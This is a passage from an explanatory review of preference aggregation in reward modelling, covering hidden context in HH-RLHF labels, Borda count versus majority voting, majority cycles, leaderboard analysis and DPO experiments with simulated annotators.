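| a | 0.253 | 1 | −2.07 |
| b | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| c | −0.018 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The predicted rates are 60.0% for a over b, 60.7% for a over c and 90.0% for b over c, whereas the single-score fit was wrong by 13.6 percentage points on every pair. Shrinking the two small standard deviations further brings the predictions arbitrarily close to the true rates. Ranking by mean puts a first, as the majority does. A cautious developer who ranks responses by their 1st percentile would put b first and a last. The developer can therefore use the method to see that a is divisive, but still has to decide what to do about it.

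To summarise a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the explained variance,

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average of s(a)²),

where the variance and the average run over the responses. A value near 1 means that the responses themselves account for nearly all the variation in scores, and a low value points to hidden context. In the running example, r² is only about 0.04.

The fitted distributions represent disagreement, not uncertainty from a small sample, so more data would not shrink them to single points. But they are only one possible explanation of the labels, since many populations produce the same preference rates. The loss also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both responses. In the coin-toss simulation, the method still gave wide distributions to the alternatives above 0.8, where the hidden context matters.

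### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the HH-RLHF data, in which about half the labels are for helpfulness and half are for harmlessness. They trained language-model reward models on each half and on the combined data.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
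| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so both detected the conflict. The level of r² is harder to interpret, because the same helpfulness labels give 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other. A developer could therefore use r² to compare data sets, but not to measure how much annotators disagree.

The researchers also tested the reward models on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, each paired with a safe and an unsafe response. The model trained in the standard way on the combined labels scored the unsafe response higher in 25% of cases, compared with 52% for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 4% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. On ordinary answers, however, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful response higher only half the time, which is no better than chance.

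Distributional preference learning improved safety only when the researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their scores, which penalises any response that scores well on one criterion and badly on the other. With this ranking, the mean-and-variance model preferred the unsafe response in 20% of cases and the categorical model in 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was about two percentage points below that of the standard model. When the researchers ranked responses by mean score instead, the two distributional models preferred the unsafe response in 31% and 32% of cases, slightly more often than the standard model did.

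Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the standard model's errors to the Borda count, but this is an interpretation. The data set has only two responses per prompt, so a response's win rate cannot be averaged over several rivals. The criterion may also be only partly hidden, because a harmful request suggests that the label concerns harmlessness. The researchers tested which response each reward model scored higher, but did not train a chatbot on the rewards.

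The study's figures come from 2023 reward models and are weak evidence about current systems. Later experiments examined the same question for DPO and for data in which several people rank the same responses.

### Linear rewards on rankings by several people

Nasipuri and colleagues compared linear logistic training with the linear part of their method. The method minimises the corrections needed to satisfy the voting axioms and penalises the linear part's errors. They counted how often each reward reversed a unanimous or majority preference.

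Their main simulation has 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features. Each annotator's ranking is a noisy copy of the same reference ranking, which comes from a linear reward. The noise ranges from none, where all annotators agree, to a level at which all rankings are equally likely. Logistic training produced more violations than their method, and the difference grew as the annotators disagreed more.

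The real rankings come from the Machine Deliberation data, which Google DeepMind collected for a study of whether AI can help people find common ground. The data contain 2,710 elections. In each one, five participants ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections, used an existing language model to turn each question and statement into 768 features, and fitted one linear reward to all 2,000 statements.

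| Preferences reversed | Linear logistic training | Nasipuri and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| Total | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The total fell by 16.12 percentage points, which Nasipuri and colleagues report as a 16.12% reduction. In relative terms, their method removed about 92% of the violations.

The comparison favours their method in several ways. Their method directly penalises the errors that the table counts, whereas logistic training minimises a different loss. The paper describes no test on held-out elections, so the figures measure how well each reward fits known rankings, not how well it predicts new ones. The logistic fit also ran for at most 100 iterations, which may have stopped it short of its optimum.

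Further experiments on 500 elections show how much the result depends on the number of features. The researchers compressed the 768 features into fewer, which made both methods less able to fit individual rankings.

| Features | Total reversed, logistic | Total reversed, their method | Unanimous reversed, logistic | Unanimous reversed, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
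| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

With 150 features, their method's overall advantage shrinks to about two percentage points. Logistic training also reverses fewer unanimous preferences than their method in all three compressed settings shown. This is probably because the logistic loss gives more weight to a 5–0 preference than to a 3–2 one, while their programme penalises both equally.

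The experiment confirms that linear logistic training can reverse unanimous preferences in real rankings, as well as in the artificial examples used in the proofs. But it doesn't show why some majorities are reversed. Some reversals may occur because the Borda count depends on the size of each majority, and others because the reward is restricted to be linear. Fitting an unrestricted reward to the same elections would separate the two effects.

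### How much annotators disagree

The percentages for the Machine Deliberation data imply that the five participants were unanimous on about a quarter of the preferences. The total is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the number of preferences of each kind, and 0.25 × 2.24 + 0.75 × 22.71 is about 17.6, close to the total of 17.51%. The figures for Nasipuri and colleagues' own method give the same share.

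At least one of the five participants dissented on roughly three-quarters of the pairs with a majority preference. If they had all chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on only one pair in 16, so they agreed more often than chance would predict. These participants were judging statements for a deliberation, and the rate of dissent is probably different for other tasks, such as judging answers to programming questions. A majority of three to two is weak evidence of what most people in a larger population would prefer.

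### How often the Borda order contradicts a majority

The broadest evidence on this issue comes from Pew Research Center surveys, although Shirali and colleagues analysed them for a different purpose. They estimated preference rates for the answer options in 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, as they did for the question about electric vehicles. They then asked whether a different sampling distribution D would change the Borda ranking of the options.

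The ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and in 136 of those (9% of all questions) the top option changed. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking.

These counts also limit how often the Borda ranking can contradict a majority. Suppose nearly all the samples are a or b. The other options then hardly affect the Borda scores, so a scores higher than b exactly when a majority prefers a to b. A ranking that stays the same under every D must therefore agree with the majority on every pair. Likewise, an option that stays on top under every D must win or tie every pairwise vote.

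| Event under equal sampling | Largest possible share of questions |
|---|---|
| The Borda ranking contradicts at least one majority | 20% |
| The Borda count misses a Condorcet winner | 9% |

Both limits assume that Shirali and colleagues' search covered every possible D, and both rest on estimated preferences. Survey answers such as "very likely" and "not at all likely" also lie on a natural scale, which may make conflicts rarer than among free-form responses. Still, the figures suggest that the Borda order and the majority order often agree in practice, even in a politically divided population.

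No one appears to have published a count of the same kind for language-model responses compared by human annotators. One could be made from the Machine Deliberation data, because five rankings of the same four statements are enough to determine every majority, every Borda score and any Condorcet winner. Nasipuri and colleagues report a different measurement, of violations for rewards that share one set of weights across all elections.

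### Majority cycles

Nasipuri and colleagues do not report how many of the elections contained a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in practice, but that study predates current language models. How often cycles occur among human-labelled responses therefore remains an open question.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in data about language models, but the voters are performance measures rather than annotators. It uses results from the HELM benchmark on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each of six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, counts as a vote for the model that scores better on it. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. One of the cycles consists of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5-14b.

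This high figure is less surprising given that a subject counts as cyclic if any three models form a cycle under any three of the measures. Even 20 models would give 22,800 combinations of three models and three measures, and about one in 18 would form a cycle if the rankings were random. The result shows that conflicting criteria easily produce some cycle in a large set of alternatives. It is not an estimate of how often people's preferences form cycles, and the study did not fit a Bradley-Terry model to these votes.

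### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena might be easier to study because they collect many votes on a limited set of AI models. A researcher could check whether the higher-ranked model in each pair also won most of the direct votes between the two. No published study appears to have done this, or to have measured how often a leaderboard fails to put a Condorcet winner first.

Such a check would need care near the top of the table, where models are closely matched. If 51% of voters prefer one model to another, a sample of 1,000 votes will show a majority for the less popular one about a quarter of the time, so many apparent contradictions would be due to chance. Voters also write their own prompts, so a cycle could arise because different pairs of models were compared on different prompts.

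### Random pairs compared with full tournaments

Other experiments address which pairs people should label when labels are scarce. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated comparisons between 100 items, each with one true value. The item with the higher value usually won, though ties were possible, and the item with the lower value won less often as the difference grew. They measured the correlation between the estimated and true values.

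The method called Borda-Copeland is a Borda count on a full tournament, in which every item is compared with every other. "Copeland" refers to how the pairs were chosen, not to the Copeland rule. One full tournament took 4,950 comparisons and gave a correlation of about 0.96. Most of the other methods used around 550 comparisons. With that many comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs did better than a Borda count on random pairs, but worse than methods that chose each new pair based on earlier results.

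The best of these adaptive methods, Swiss InfoGain, favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. Repeated full tournaments clearly outperformed it only after more than 15,000 comparisons. With many comparisons, the full tournaments did best, and Bradley-Terry training on random pairs needed about 20,000 to match them.

By the Borda theorem, the Borda count and a Bradley-Terry model with an unrestricted reward rank the items identically after a full tournament. The advantage in ranking must therefore come mainly from the even coverage of pairs, not from using the Borda count instead of a Bradley-Terry model on the same data.

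The simulation also leaves out conflicting preferences. Each item has a single true value, so the Borda order and the majority order both match the true order, and the simulation tests only how fast each method finds it. Adaptive methods compare some pairs far more often than others, and the Borda theorem does not cover such data in general. When annotators disagree, a method that learns quickly in this simulation might therefore settle on a ranking that depends on which pairs it compared.

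### From rankings to trained language models

Shirali and colleagues come closest to testing how disagreement affects a trained model. They started with a simulation of DPO in which 40 prompts and 40 responses lie on a circle. There are three equally common types of annotator. The first prefers responses at the prompt's own position, the second prefers those 10 steps clockwise from it, and the third prefers those 10 steps anticlockwise. The average reward is highest near the positions preferred by the second and third types, but DPO favoured the prompt's own position. Its ranking of the responses largely matched their Borda scores, and the researchers attribute the small differences to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

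The methods that use information about annotators did better. Adding the correction for disagreement moved the policy towards the two outer positions, and strengthening the correction beyond its theoretical value moved the policy further. Training with the loss that uses only unanimous labels produced a policy close to the one that maximises average reward.

The larger experiment used Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B. Shirali and colleagues kept the prompts and responses from the HH-RLHF data but replaced the human labels with labels from three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. They fine-tuned the model both as a reward model and with DPO, then measured how often the resulting scores agreed with the average reward on test pairs.

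| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a random type for each pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| A unanimous label from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels raised agreement by 4.3 percentage points in both cases, or 368 test pairs. For each pair, the researchers drew new labels from all three types until all three agreed. If the types choose the longer text with probabilities of 95%, 50% and 5%, this takes about 21 rounds, or 63 labels, while standard training uses one. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better for a fixed number of labels.

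The columns also differ much more than the rows. With the same kind of labels, DPO agreed with the average reward about 22 percentage points less often than the reward model did. The two methods are equivalent under ideal conditions, but here the practical difficulty of training a policy mattered more than how the labels combined the three types' preferences.

Even this experiment measures rankings more than behaviour. For DPO, the test compares the induced rewards of existing responses. This doesn't show what the fine-tuned model would write, because a model can score one response above another and still be unlikely to produce either.

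The simulated annotators also differ only in the length they prefer. Length is easy for a model to detect, and a disagreement about it is much simpler than one about tone or politics. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on conflicting labels from real annotators and then checked whether its responses favour the Borda winner over the majority's choice.
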